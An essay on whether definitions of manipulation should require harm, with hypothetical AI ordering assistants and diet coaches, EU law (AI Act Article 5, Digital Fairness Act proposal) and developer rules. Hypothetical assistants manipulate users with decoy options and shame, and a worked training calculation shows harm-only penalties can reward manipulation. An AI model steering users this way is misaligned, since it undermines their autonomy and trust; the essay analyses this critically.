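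Thomas Hill's 1984 paper *Autonomy and Benevolent Lies* suggests a version that doesn't depend on whether anyone's choices change. Suppose a doctor tells a widow that her husband died instantly, although he didn't. The lie comforts her, and none of her decisions depend on the truth. Hill's idea is that people who want to live in rational control of their lives have a reason to object even to a kind lie, because it gives them a false picture of their situation. Some widows would rather not know, but the doctor didn't ask, and so decided for her how much she would know about her own life. Hill's idea fits benevolent lies better than it fits the meal case, where everything on the screen is true and the user gets at most a slightly wrong impression of how two dinners compare.

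### Using people as means

In an earlier paper, Hill traced the idea that we should reason with people instead of manipulating them to Kant's duty of respect. On a Kantian explanation, manipulation is wrong because it treats someone as a device to operate. Claudia Mills says that manipulators are interested in reasons only as "causal levers", so they will use a bad reason as readily as a good one if it works. Irving's remark about the rival fits this description. Spite is a poor reason for Tonya to stay away, and he used it because he expected it to move her.

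Kant seems to have had a very intellectual idea of rational agency. If respecting people means treating them as that kind of agent, it might rule out every appeal to emotion, including harmless ones. This worry applies less to Massimo Renzo's version. Renzo thinks that manipulators leave people's ability to respond to reasons intact and exploit it, so that the target's own thinking helps bring about what the manipulator wants. An appeal to emotion that helps someone see their reasons more clearly doesn't exploit that ability.

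Renzo argues that manipulation imposes the manipulator's end on the target even when it serves the target's own ends. On this view, someone who manipulates you into reaching your goal treats your happiness as an end, but doesn't treat you as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. "I am still imposing my end on you," Renzo writes, and that end is that you achieve your goal.

The reply works well for the meal case, where the user never asked anyone to improve their diet. It is less convincing in the coach case, because a user who asks for help with a diet has invited the assistant to share that goal. Renzo could say that the user asked for help in trying and kept the right to decide how hard to try and when to give up. That seems a fair reading of most such requests, but not of one from a user who wrote "don't let me quit".

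Another difficulty is that honest persuaders have ends for other people too. A doctor who gives a smoker good reasons to stop wants the smoker to stop, and nobody would say that the doctor imposes this end. The doctor leaves the decision to the smoker, but Tonya also made her own decision after Irving's call, at least in Buss's sense. To explain why Irving imposed an end and the doctor didn't, Renzo has to say that giving someone a poor reason interferes with their decision in a way that giving a good one doesn't. This is plausible, but the objection then depends on Renzo's account of how manipulation works and won't persuade someone who doubts that account.

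### Infringing some other right

Gibert thinks nothing about manipulation itself makes it wrong. On her view, manipulating someone is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right they have against interference. She supports this with cases of manipulation that she thinks aren't even pro tanto wrong. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the ties, so that the ties look cheap by comparison. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, and the opponent starts taking bad risks. A police negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity.

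Parmer replies that several of these practices are morally controversial. Some writers on negotiation reject misleading and bluffing, and want the parties to look for agreements that suit both sides. American football has penalties for unsportsmanlike conduct. Even if such manipulation is permissible, that may be because the conventions of the activity permit it. The conventions of boxing allow boxers to knock each other out, but that doesn't show that knocking people out is normally innocent.

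Gibert objects that an exemption of this kind would be strangely selective. In a business negotiation, for example, it would cover flattering someone's ego but not shaming them with sensitive information about their past. Parmer doesn't find this strange. If you let someone into your house, they aren't trespassing, but they still can't smash the furniture. Similarly, a negotiator might give up the right not to be manipulated but keep the right to privacy. Parmer seems right, although someone would still have to work out which rights people give up in which activities.

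Parmer also thinks that Gibert has to explain why people so often complain of being manipulated if manipulation is never what wrongs them. In a case Gibert discusses, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that he has no chance with Sue. Gibert says this infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds the answer ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of such rights and would need one that forbids misleading people but permits manipulating them.

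Gibert's view does have an advantage with the two phone calls. People object strongly when Irving lies to Tonya and only faintly when he mentions the rival, as we would expect if the main wrong were infringing her right not to be deceived. The meal case is harder because putting a decoy on a menu is much like showing suits before ties, so if the saleswoman is innocent, the assistant might be too. But customers know the saleswoman works for the shop, whereas users may reasonably expect an assistant to work for them. If that expectation gives users a right to a fair comparison, the decoy infringes it even when they enjoy the meal.

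By contrast, Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, argues for a moral right against manipulation itself. Sunstein is more cautious about a legal right, which could easily be vague or cover too much, and suggests that the law begin by prohibiting the most egregious practices. Sunstein also treats some manipulation as a form of theft, which fits tricking someone into handing over money much better than using a decoy to get them to eat a salad.

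### Manipulation as a social lubricant

Cohen goes further than Gibert and argues that manipulation is "not even typically bad". He thinks it seems bad because the most extreme examples are bad. In his book, he counts many ordinary kindnesses as manipulation, such as using non-rational means to calm people's insecurities so that they can get along. A host who laughs too loudly at a shy guest's joke to put the guest at ease would probably qualify.

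Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation isn't pro tanto wrong, because no wrong-making feature is present in every case. Some cases involve no deception, others no exploitation, and others no disrespect for autonomy. He also argues that manipulation isn't pro tanto bad, because a good human life depends on it. It helps people cooperate and understand one another where rational persuasion would fail or make things worse.

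The first argument has a gap, because every case of manipulation could have some feature that makes it wrong even if no single feature were common to all of them. Cohen therefore needs a case with no such feature, and the host is a reasonable candidate. The laugh is slightly deceptive, but it is hard to believe that the host has wronged the guest even a little. Someone who thinks manipulation is presumptively wrong could say that the presumption lapses at dinner parties, but the presumption would mean little if it lapsed in most everyday contexts.

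Noggle replies that a broad, neutral definition of manipulation leaves out part of what people usually mean by the word, since people who call something manipulation are usually criticising it. The definition also doesn't explain why the wrongful cases are wrong. Both points are fair, but neither shows that Cohen is mistaken about the host.

Even if Cohen is right that manipulation is not wrong as such, the argument against harm-only accounts still holds. He can accept that a particular guilt trip is wrong because it shows disrespect, whether or not it helps. Gibert can accept this too, since someone can infringe a right without doing any harm, as Albert did. Only someone who thinks an act must cause or risk harm to be wrong has to reject the premise that manipulation can be wrong even when it helps its target.

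### Taking away the risk

A consequentialist who cares only about welfare may think that manipulation is not wrong when it helps its target, and can still explain why it seems wrong. *Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) gives two separate objections to manipulation. The Kantian objection is that it insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfarist objection is that it replaces the choices of people who probably know their own situation best with the choices of outsiders who probably lack important information.

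People who manipulate others to help them often misjudge what is good for them, and those who are wrong may feel just as sure as those who are right. We may therefore do best to disapprove of all such manipulation, even when it turns out well, much as we blame a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. This slightly revises the harm-only view, so that manipulation is wrong if it causes or risks harm. The argument as stated does not refute the revised view, since manipulation that helped someone may still have recklessly risked harming them.

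The welfarist explanation is stronger for some choices than for others. Users know how hungry they are and what they like, so an assistant that overrides their choice of dinner can easily get it wrong. A patient choosing between two drugs knows much less than the doctor, so the explanation is weaker there. Supporters of nudging would add that even when people are well informed, their biases can cancel out that advantage.

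To test whether risk explains the whole intuition, suppose an ordering assistant never misjudges what is good for a user. It can show either of two screens, both certain to lead to the same dinner and the same enjoyment. One explains why the healthier dish would suit the user, and the other uses a decoy. Nobody will ever find out which one the assistant used, and the choice won't affect how it behaves in future or how much people trust it. If risk were the whole explanation, using the decoy would be no worse than giving the explanation.

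Many people would probably still prefer an honest assistant to a manipulative one that never makes mistakes. The consequentialist can reply that this preference is a habit formed in a world where manipulators do make mistakes, and that it persists even when we stipulate that there is no such risk, just as people can feel afraid on a glass floor they know will hold. This reply is serious because few of us can fully imagine an assistant that never errs, and we may still be assuming some risk without noticing.

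But the same reply would answer the objection to Albert's nap. Rules against entering other people's houses prevent much harm, so the feeling that Albert wronged Victor could also be a habit left over from riskier intrusions. A consequentialist can consistently accept that Albert wronged nobody, but anyone who thinks he did wrong Victor has a reason to doubt that habit fully explains these feelings.

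The consequentialist could also count the steering itself as process harm. That would explain the preference for the honest screen, but the consequentialist would have to give up the idea that only outcomes such as health and enjoyment matter.

The remaining intuition seems real but fairly weak. It is a reason to choose the honest screen over the decoy when both work equally well, but it might not be enough to rule out the decoy if only the decoy would get a user with heart disease to eat properly. The intuition is stronger where the manipulation involves a lie, and perhaps also where an assistant steers someone's choices for years.

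No actual assistant meets the stipulation, so for now Kantians and welfarists can object to most of the same behaviour, as Sunstein expects. They will disagree more as assistants get better at predicting what is good for people, because each improvement weakens the welfarist's objection to the decoy but not the Kantian's, which doesn't depend on the assistant being wrong.

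## Whether definitions should drop the harm condition

The right definition of manipulation depends partly on how it will be used. Someone can believe that a decoy wrongs a user even when it leads them to a healthier dinner they enjoy, and still want to leave decoys out of a legal definition. Many small wrongs are legal, and a regulator that had to pursue every decoy would have little time for other work. European law already has some rules with a harm condition and some without one.

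### The ban in the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a web page from the German regulator. It prohibits an AI practice only if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
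3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to the person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, explains each condition but is not binding. The Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as ones that aim to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or psychological vulnerabilities. Nobody has to intend harm, or even intend to manipulate. A system can qualify if it learned the techniques from its training data or because they improved its ratings. A decoy plausibly meets this condition,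 since it exploits a bias. The Commission also lists misdirection as a subliminal technique, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people fail to notice another.

The condition about distortion is harder to meet. The Commission requires a substantial impact on people's ability to decide. In the meal case, the decoy and the default do change what the user orders, but the user can still read the menu and compare the dishes. The case might therefore fall outside the ban whether or not it causes harm, and deleting the harm condition from Article 5 wouldn't make every decoy illegal.

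Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To decide whether it is significant, the Commission suggests looking at how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't qualify. The condition also covers harm to people other than the person influenced. Suppose the assistant in the equal-options case handles most of a town's takeaway orders and steers them all away from one restaurant. Every diner eats just as well, but the restaurant's owner could lose the business. It's unclear whether a court would consider this significant harm under Article 5, but the wording seems to allow it.

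The Commission gives an example close to the coach case. A company offers a chatbot to help people live healthily, but the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities in a way that leads them into unhealthy habits, such as exercising hard without rest or water. If it is reasonable to expect that some users will follow this advice and have a heart attack, the ban applies, even though the company meant well. If the chatbot exploited the same vulnerabilities to get people to rest and drink enough water, the ban wouldn't apply, because nobody would be significantly harmed.

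The Commission doesn't deny that the second chatbot manipulates people. It says that in many cases a system may use manipulative techniques without reaching the harm threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that some manipulation may be acceptable if it does no significant harm, and cites the Commission's example of a music platform that detects users' moods and recommends songs to match. In the AI Act, "manipulative" therefore describes a kind of technique, and the harm condition limits which uses of it are banned.

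The penalties help explain the limit. Companies that break Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says the article needs a narrow reading because violations interfere the most with other people's freedom and bring the highest fines. But it justifies the ban mostly by appeal to autonomy and dignity. The Commission wants to stop AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends", a Kantian complaint that someone can have without having lost anything.

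### Rules about distorted decisions

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act has no harm condition. It prohibits online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make "free and informed decisions". Brenncke (2023), in *Regulating Dark Patterns*, argues that EU rules on manipulative interfaces are really about consumers' autonomy. California's privacy law, which Brenncke also discusses, defines a dark pattern as an interface that has the substantial effect of subverting or impairing a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice, so an interface can be a dark pattern even if it leaves the user better off.

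Article 25 doesn't cover practices that already fall under data protection law or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The directive, the EU's general law on how businesses may treat consumers, prohibits misleading, aggressive and otherwise unfair practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision about a purchase that they wouldn't otherwise have taken. A regulator doesn't have to show that the consumer lost money, or even that anyone's behaviour changed. A trader can also break the rules by presenting accurate information in a way that distorts the decision. In principle, the directive could therefore cover the meal case, where every statement on the screen is true.

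In practice, much depends on how the average consumer is defined. Brenncke reports that many scholars take the average consumer to be a rational economic actor, who wouldn't fall for a decoy. This reading was weakened in November 2024, when the EU's Court of Justice held in *Compass Banca* that the definition leaves open the possibility that cognitive biases impair a consumer's decisions.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the directive (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Article 10(1) would prohibit online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. This article resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but would apply to every trader with an online interface. The proposal also contains a blacklist of designs that would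 always be unfair, which the Commission could extend without new legislation. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, haven't taken positions, so the proposal is not yet law.

Article 13 of the same proposal applies a harm condition to a different practice, personalised pricing. It would prohibit setting prices by profiling people only where this is reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader can be reasonably sure that the customer is under age or vulnerable. The difference may be sensible, because personalised pricing includes discounts for people who couldn't otherwise afford something, and a ban on all of it would take away some good deals. But defenders of nudging would also argue that a ban on all nudging by default would take away some defaults that help people.

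Harm also helps to justify the proposal as a whole. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) cites the Commission's estimate that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, including the value of lost time. As with speed limits, lawmakers can adopt a rule because a practice usually harms people, without requiring proof of harm for each violation. The proposal also covers AI agents that act on people's behalf, though *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open how well the proposal would protect consumers who use such agents.

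### Developers' own rules

AI companies' rules differ in much the same way. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, had no harm condition on manipulation. It told Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency, and to appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing an influence, the constitution treated that as a warning sign. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec barred the assistant from steering users toward an agenda of its own, including by psychological manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework concerned models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings so much that severe harm at scale could reasonably be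 expected. Companies revise these documents often, so the current wording may differ.

Anthropic's wording rules out the decoy in the meal case, however healthy the dinner. It also rules out the coach's remark, unless shame is an accurate and relevant response to a takeaway. OpenAI's wording applies less clearly, because the company that runs the ordering assistant wants to sell healthier food or earn a commission, and it is not obvious that the assistant shares that aim. None of the three test cases comes close to the threshold in Google DeepMind's framework.

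However, the constitution and the Model Spec set out how a model should behave in every conversation, while the framework helps a company decide when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. A model's ability to steer people towards salads with a decoy option would be a strange reason to add those safeguards. Google DeepMind also uses a wider idea of manipulation when it tests models. Akbulut and colleagues include process harm partly because testers can reliably observe a model's behaviour before release, whereas most of the consequences come later. They add that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to a society.

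### Tutors, thrillers and health warnings

The main argument for keeping a harm condition is that definitions without one cover too much. Carroll and colleagues make this point about proposals to treat all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Their example is a system that uses reinforcement learning to order a student's maths exercises. The system has an incentive to change what the student believes, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive.

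When an AI tutor chooses the order of a student's exercises, its influence is partly hidden, because the student probably doesn't know why they come in that order. Under a harm condition, this isn't manipulation because learning maths does the student no harm. That is the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose the tutor misjudges one student, skips fractions, and the student fails an exam as a result. The tutor has now influenced and harmed the student, yet it still seems to have taught badly rather than manipulated them. The reason it isn't manipulation in either case is that the exercises work by giving the student mathematics to think about.

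Suppose the tutor gets students to practise more by falsely telling each of them that the rest of the class has already finished, and their marks improve. Most people would call this manipulation, but a harm condition would exclude it along with the innocent tutor's behaviour. The example from Carroll and colleagues is a good objection to a definition with no clause about harm or method, but a much weaker one if the definition still requires the influence to evade or impair people's reasoning, or to put them under pressure.

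A thriller is a harder case because a clause about method doesn't obviously exclude it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a murder mystery. The story frightens them, plants clues that falsely point to the gardener, and keeps them reading until two in the morning. The chatbot has deliberately caused a false belief and a fear of something that isn't there, and may get a better rating because of it. Kenton and colleagues accepted that their definition might include stories like this. The obvious reason to exclude the thriller is that the reader asked to be misled as part of the story. That reason would not excuse the same false clues in a news summary.

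Graphic warnings on cigarette packets need a third explanation, since smokers don't ask for them. If anything excuses them, it is that the fear they cause is proportionate to the risk, as with an accurate warning about salt. A definition can therefore exclude all three examples without mentioning harm, but only by addressing reasons, consent and proportion. A harm condition excludes them all in a single clause, and people who write rules have good reason to value that simplicity.

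### The case for keeping the condition

A harm condition makes a definition easier to enforce, because financial losses recorded in bank statements are easier to check than someone's reasoning. Ordinary commerce is also full of small distortions. If every one of them counted as manipulation, regulators would have to choose which to pursue, and companies couldn't predict the choice. A harm threshold would give regulators and companies a rough idea of which cases are serious.

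Large fines strengthen this argument, because a company that risks losing 7% of its turnover may remove useful defaults along with manipulative ones. But the EU doesn't consistently tie large fines to harm. Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, and the rule on manipulative interfaces has no harm condition. The proposal reserves the Commission's own powers, the heaviest form of enforcement, for widespread infringements with a European dimension. So enforcement needs a threshold, but the threshold can be something other than harm, such as how far a practice has spread.

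Some harms are also harder to establish than a loss that appears on a bank statement. The Commission admits that psychological harm is difficult to measure and may build up over time. Article 5 also covers harm that is reasonably likely, so regulators will often have to forecast harm, and a forecast can be as open to dispute as a judgment about someone's reasoning.

A harm condition can also spread to related concepts where it looks out of place. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) suggests definitions for several terms in a draft of the Act, and says an AI system deceives someone only if it aims to distort their understanding, preferences or behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Under this definition, a chatbot that invents a study to get someone to eat more vegetables isn't deceiving them. That is a poor account of what deception is, though it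 may be acceptable as a limit on what the law punishes.

### The case for dropping it

People disagree about which influences are harmful, and Carroll and colleagues expect any attempt to list harmful changes in beliefs or preferences to be politically fraught. An assistant that uses a decoy to steer people away from meat has helped them by one view of health and ethics, but by another it has interfered with their enjoyment, their traditions and some farmers' incomes. If a definition includes a harm condition, the two sides have to settle this argument before they can agree on whether the assistant manipulated anyone. Without the condition, they could agree that it used a decoy and then argue about whether that was justified.

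Harm may also appear long after the influence. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, discusses therapeutic chatbots that reinforce a user's low mood over weeks, months or years. The AI Act covers harm that accumulates, but Krook thinks it is unlikely to prevent this kind because each conversation looks insignificant. Franklin and colleagues raise a related problem. A system might change someone's preferences now and affect their behaviour much later, so a rule about behaviour could miss the change when it happens. For example, an assistant could use flattery to give a user a taste for small bets, which might be harmless fun for two years before the user loses their savings. Under a definition with a harm condition, the influence might not count as manipulation until it was too late to prevent the loss.

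The strongest reason to drop the condition comes from training. If developers penalise a model only for harmful manipulation, they leave it free to manipulate people for good ends, and may even reward it for doing so. Suppose an ordering assistant earns 1 point of reward for each healthy order. An honest explanation gets a healthy order 40% of the time and a decoy gets one 60% of the time, so without a penalty the decoy is worth 0.2 more. If a grader takes off *P* points whenever the assistant uses a decoy, honesty pays better as soon as

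$$0.6-P<0.4,\qquad\text{that is, }P>0.2$$

Now suppose the grader penalises a decoy only when it harms the user. The decoy harms one user in ten, and the grader notices half of those cases, so the penalty applies 5% of the time. Honesty then pays better only if

$$0.6-0.05P<0.4,\qquad\text{that is, }P>4$$

The penalty has to be twenty times as large. It also becomes less effective as the assistant gets better at choosing whom to steer. If the assistant harmed only one user in a hundred, the penalty would have to exceed 40, and if it harmed nobody, no penalty would make any difference. These numbers are invented and rest on the optimistic assumption that the grader spots every decoy when it looks for them, but the general point that a harm condition gives a more capable assistant more reason to manipulate doesn't depend on them.

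Such an assistant would also learn, through a lot of practice, which biases work on which people, and only its estimate of what is good for them would stop it from using that knowledge to harm them. If the estimate were wrong, or if someone gave the assistant a different goal, the techniques would still work. It's an open question how far real models would carry such habits from helpful aims to harmful ones. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one penalized for all manipulation and the other only for harmful manipulation, and then giving both a goal that conflicts with the user's interests.

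Dropping the harm condition also creates a problem in training. A grader who penalises anything that isn't an argument would penalise warmth, jokes and encouragement, and a user who has just lost a parent doesn't want an assistant that offers only evidence. The tutor and the thriller raise the same problem, and the remedy is again to describe the objectionable methods carefully. That is hard to do, and a developer who gets it wrong may end up with a cold assistant that still uses decoys.

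### Letting harm set the severity

One compromise is to classify influence as manipulation by its method and use harm only to decide how serious it is. Many countries treat speeding this way, with a small fine for driving too fast and a much heavier punishment if someone gets hurt. The meal case would count as the mildest kind of manipulation. The coach case might start mild and become more serious if the user's distress lasted. The Commission's existing factors for significant harm, such as scale, duration and reversibility, could be used to measure seriousness.

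Dropping the harm condition would mean that both sides of the argument about steering people away from meat could agree that it is manipulation while still disagreeing about its severity. It would also make records more accurate, because a company that used decoys on a million people without harming any of them would have a million instances to report instead of none.

The compromise is hard to apply when the harm is zero. If the company then faces no penalty, the compromise works in practice like a harm condition, and a model trained with penalties proportional to harm would behave just like the assistant in the calculation. If there is a penalty, such as a small fine or a small penalty in training, somebody has to justify it without pointing to any damage. A penalty for speeding is easier to justify because speeding puts people at risk. A decoy that promotes healthy food may put nobody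 at much risk, so the justification would have to be that manipulation is wrong in itself or that tolerating it has bad effects in the long run.

A severity scale also needs a rule about benefits. If a better dinner could cancel out the user's distress, companies would have an incentive to claim large benefits for their users, and they hold most of the data. It would be safer to count only harms on the scale and consider benefits separately when deciding whether the manipulation was justified.

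### Replacing harm with another limit

A definition could instead depend on whether something other than a reason changed the person's choice. Klenk's criterion is similar, but it depends on why the designers chose the method rather than on what moved the user. To test for such an influence, an ordering assistant could show some users the menu with the decoy and others the same menu without it. If more people order the salad when the decoy is there, and the decoy gives no information about the salad or the burger, then something other than a reason has changed their choices.

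The experiment would also detect many influences that nobody minds. A different typeface or a friendlier greeting might sell more salads. A photograph is harder to classify, because it shows people what the dish looks like but may also make them hungry. One could ignore small effects, as the AI Act does by requiring an appreciable impairment, but a pleasant typeface could easily have a bigger effect than a weak guilt trip.

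Another possible test is whether the user would accept the method if told about it. The tutor and the thriller pass easily, as does the default in the meal case for most people. The decoy probably doesn't, since few users would like learning that their assistant had listed a bad dish to make another look better. In the equal-options case, they would accept it even less readily if there were a commission. Carroll and colleagues note that people can meaningfully consent to influence, for instance by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more maths. They also suggest that platforms ask users directly what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on the platform next month.

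The test has to be about the kind of method, not its details. Someone reading a mystery agrees to false clues in general, and telling them in advance which clues are false would ruin the book. The test also gives odd results for people who don't want to hear the truth. Many smokers would reject the warning picture on a cigarette packet if asked, but that doesn't make the picture manipulative.

Acceptance can be unreliable as well. Krook cites growing evidence that labelling a system as AI can deepen people's trust in it, so a disclosure might win acceptance without helping people judge the method. Companies might also reduce the test to a consent screen that users click past. Domínguez de Olazábal already complains that the Digital Fairness Act leaves too much work to users, and this test would give them more. Parliament's 2023 amendments to the AI Act included a similar idea, an exemption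 for subliminal techniques in systems for approved therapeutic purposes if the people exposed to them gave specific informed consent. Franklin and colleagues were wary of the exemption because Europe's medicines regulator didn't regulate digital therapies. The final article doesn't include the exemption.

The two tests work better together. Influence would then be manipulative if something other than a reason changed the person's choice and the person wouldn't have accepted the method. The typeface and the thriller aren't manipulative under this definition because people accept them. The smoking warning isn't either, even if smokers don't accept it, as long as the fear is proportionate to the risk. The decoy is still manipulative. The coach case depends on whether the user would have agreed to being shamed, which seems right, although someone in a bad state of mind might agree to almost anything.

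### The options on six cases

In the table, "yes" means the case counts as manipulation. The column for dropping the harm condition assumes the definition still has a clause about method, as the working definition does. Without that clause, all six cases would count.

| Case | Keep the harm condition | Drop it | Use harm for severity only | Something other than a reason changed the choice | User wouldn't accept the method |
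|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal | No | Yes | Yes, lowest level | Yes | Probably |
| Coach | No | Yes | Yes, higher if distress lasts | Probably | Depends on the user |
| Equal options | No | Yes | Yes, lowest level | Yes | Probably |
| Maths tutor | No | No | No | No | No |
| Thriller | No | Possibly | Possibly, lowest level | Probably not | No |
| Smoking warning | No | Possibly | Possibly, lowest level | No, if the fear fits the risk | Depends on the smoker |

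With the harm condition, the answer is the same in every row, so the definition can't distinguish a decoy from a maths lesson. That is tolerable if the only aim is to find the cases that deserve a heavy fine, but it's a serious defect if the aim is to teach a model the difference. The other columns separate the tutor from the meal and equal-options cases, but their answers are more open to dispute, mostly for the thriller, the warning and the coach.

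### One definition or several

Like Noggle, Sunstein defines manipulation before judging it. He doubts that any single definition will cover everything, and offers two of his own. If he is right, researchers, developers and lawmakers don't all have to use the same definition.

Researchers have the clearest reason to leave harm out of the definition, because they can't test whether manipulation usually hurts people if they define it as harmful. A study that counted only harmful cases couldn't show whether shame helps people keep to their diets. It would be more useful to record the method, the change in people's choices and the effect on their welfare separately. Readers who care only about harmful manipulation could then pick out those cases.

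For training, the calculation above is a strong reason to drop the harm condition, but developers also need to protect ordinary warmth and good teaching. The combined test of reasons and acceptance seems the most promising here. Developers can apply it to a transcript before anyone knows how things turned out for the user, and they can get evidence about acceptance by describing the methods to users and asking whether they accept them. The test will give some wrong answers, but developers can use a broader definition than judges can, because an error in training may make an assistant slightly less charming, while one in court may cost a company a large part of its turnover.

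The law can use more than one threshold. A harm condition makes sense for a ban like Article 5, where the fines are very high and the Commission wants a narrow reading. A broader rule about distorted decisions can apply alongside it, with corrections and warnings for minor cases and large fines for widespread ones. The EU already has roughly this arrangement. The Commission says that AI systems outside the ban must still comply with consumer law, so an assistant that uses decoys for good ends could be breaking that law.

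Using different definitions of the same word does risk confusion. A company might train its assistant only to avoid what Article 5 bans and then advertise it as free of manipulation. A journalist might read that a model used manipulative cues in 30% of its replies and conclude that the model was illegal. People could avoid most of this confusion by using "manipulation" for the method and "harmful manipulation" only for cases that also cause outcome harm. Akbulut and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably, so their results would need relabelling, but their separate measures of cues and effects would fit the distinction well.
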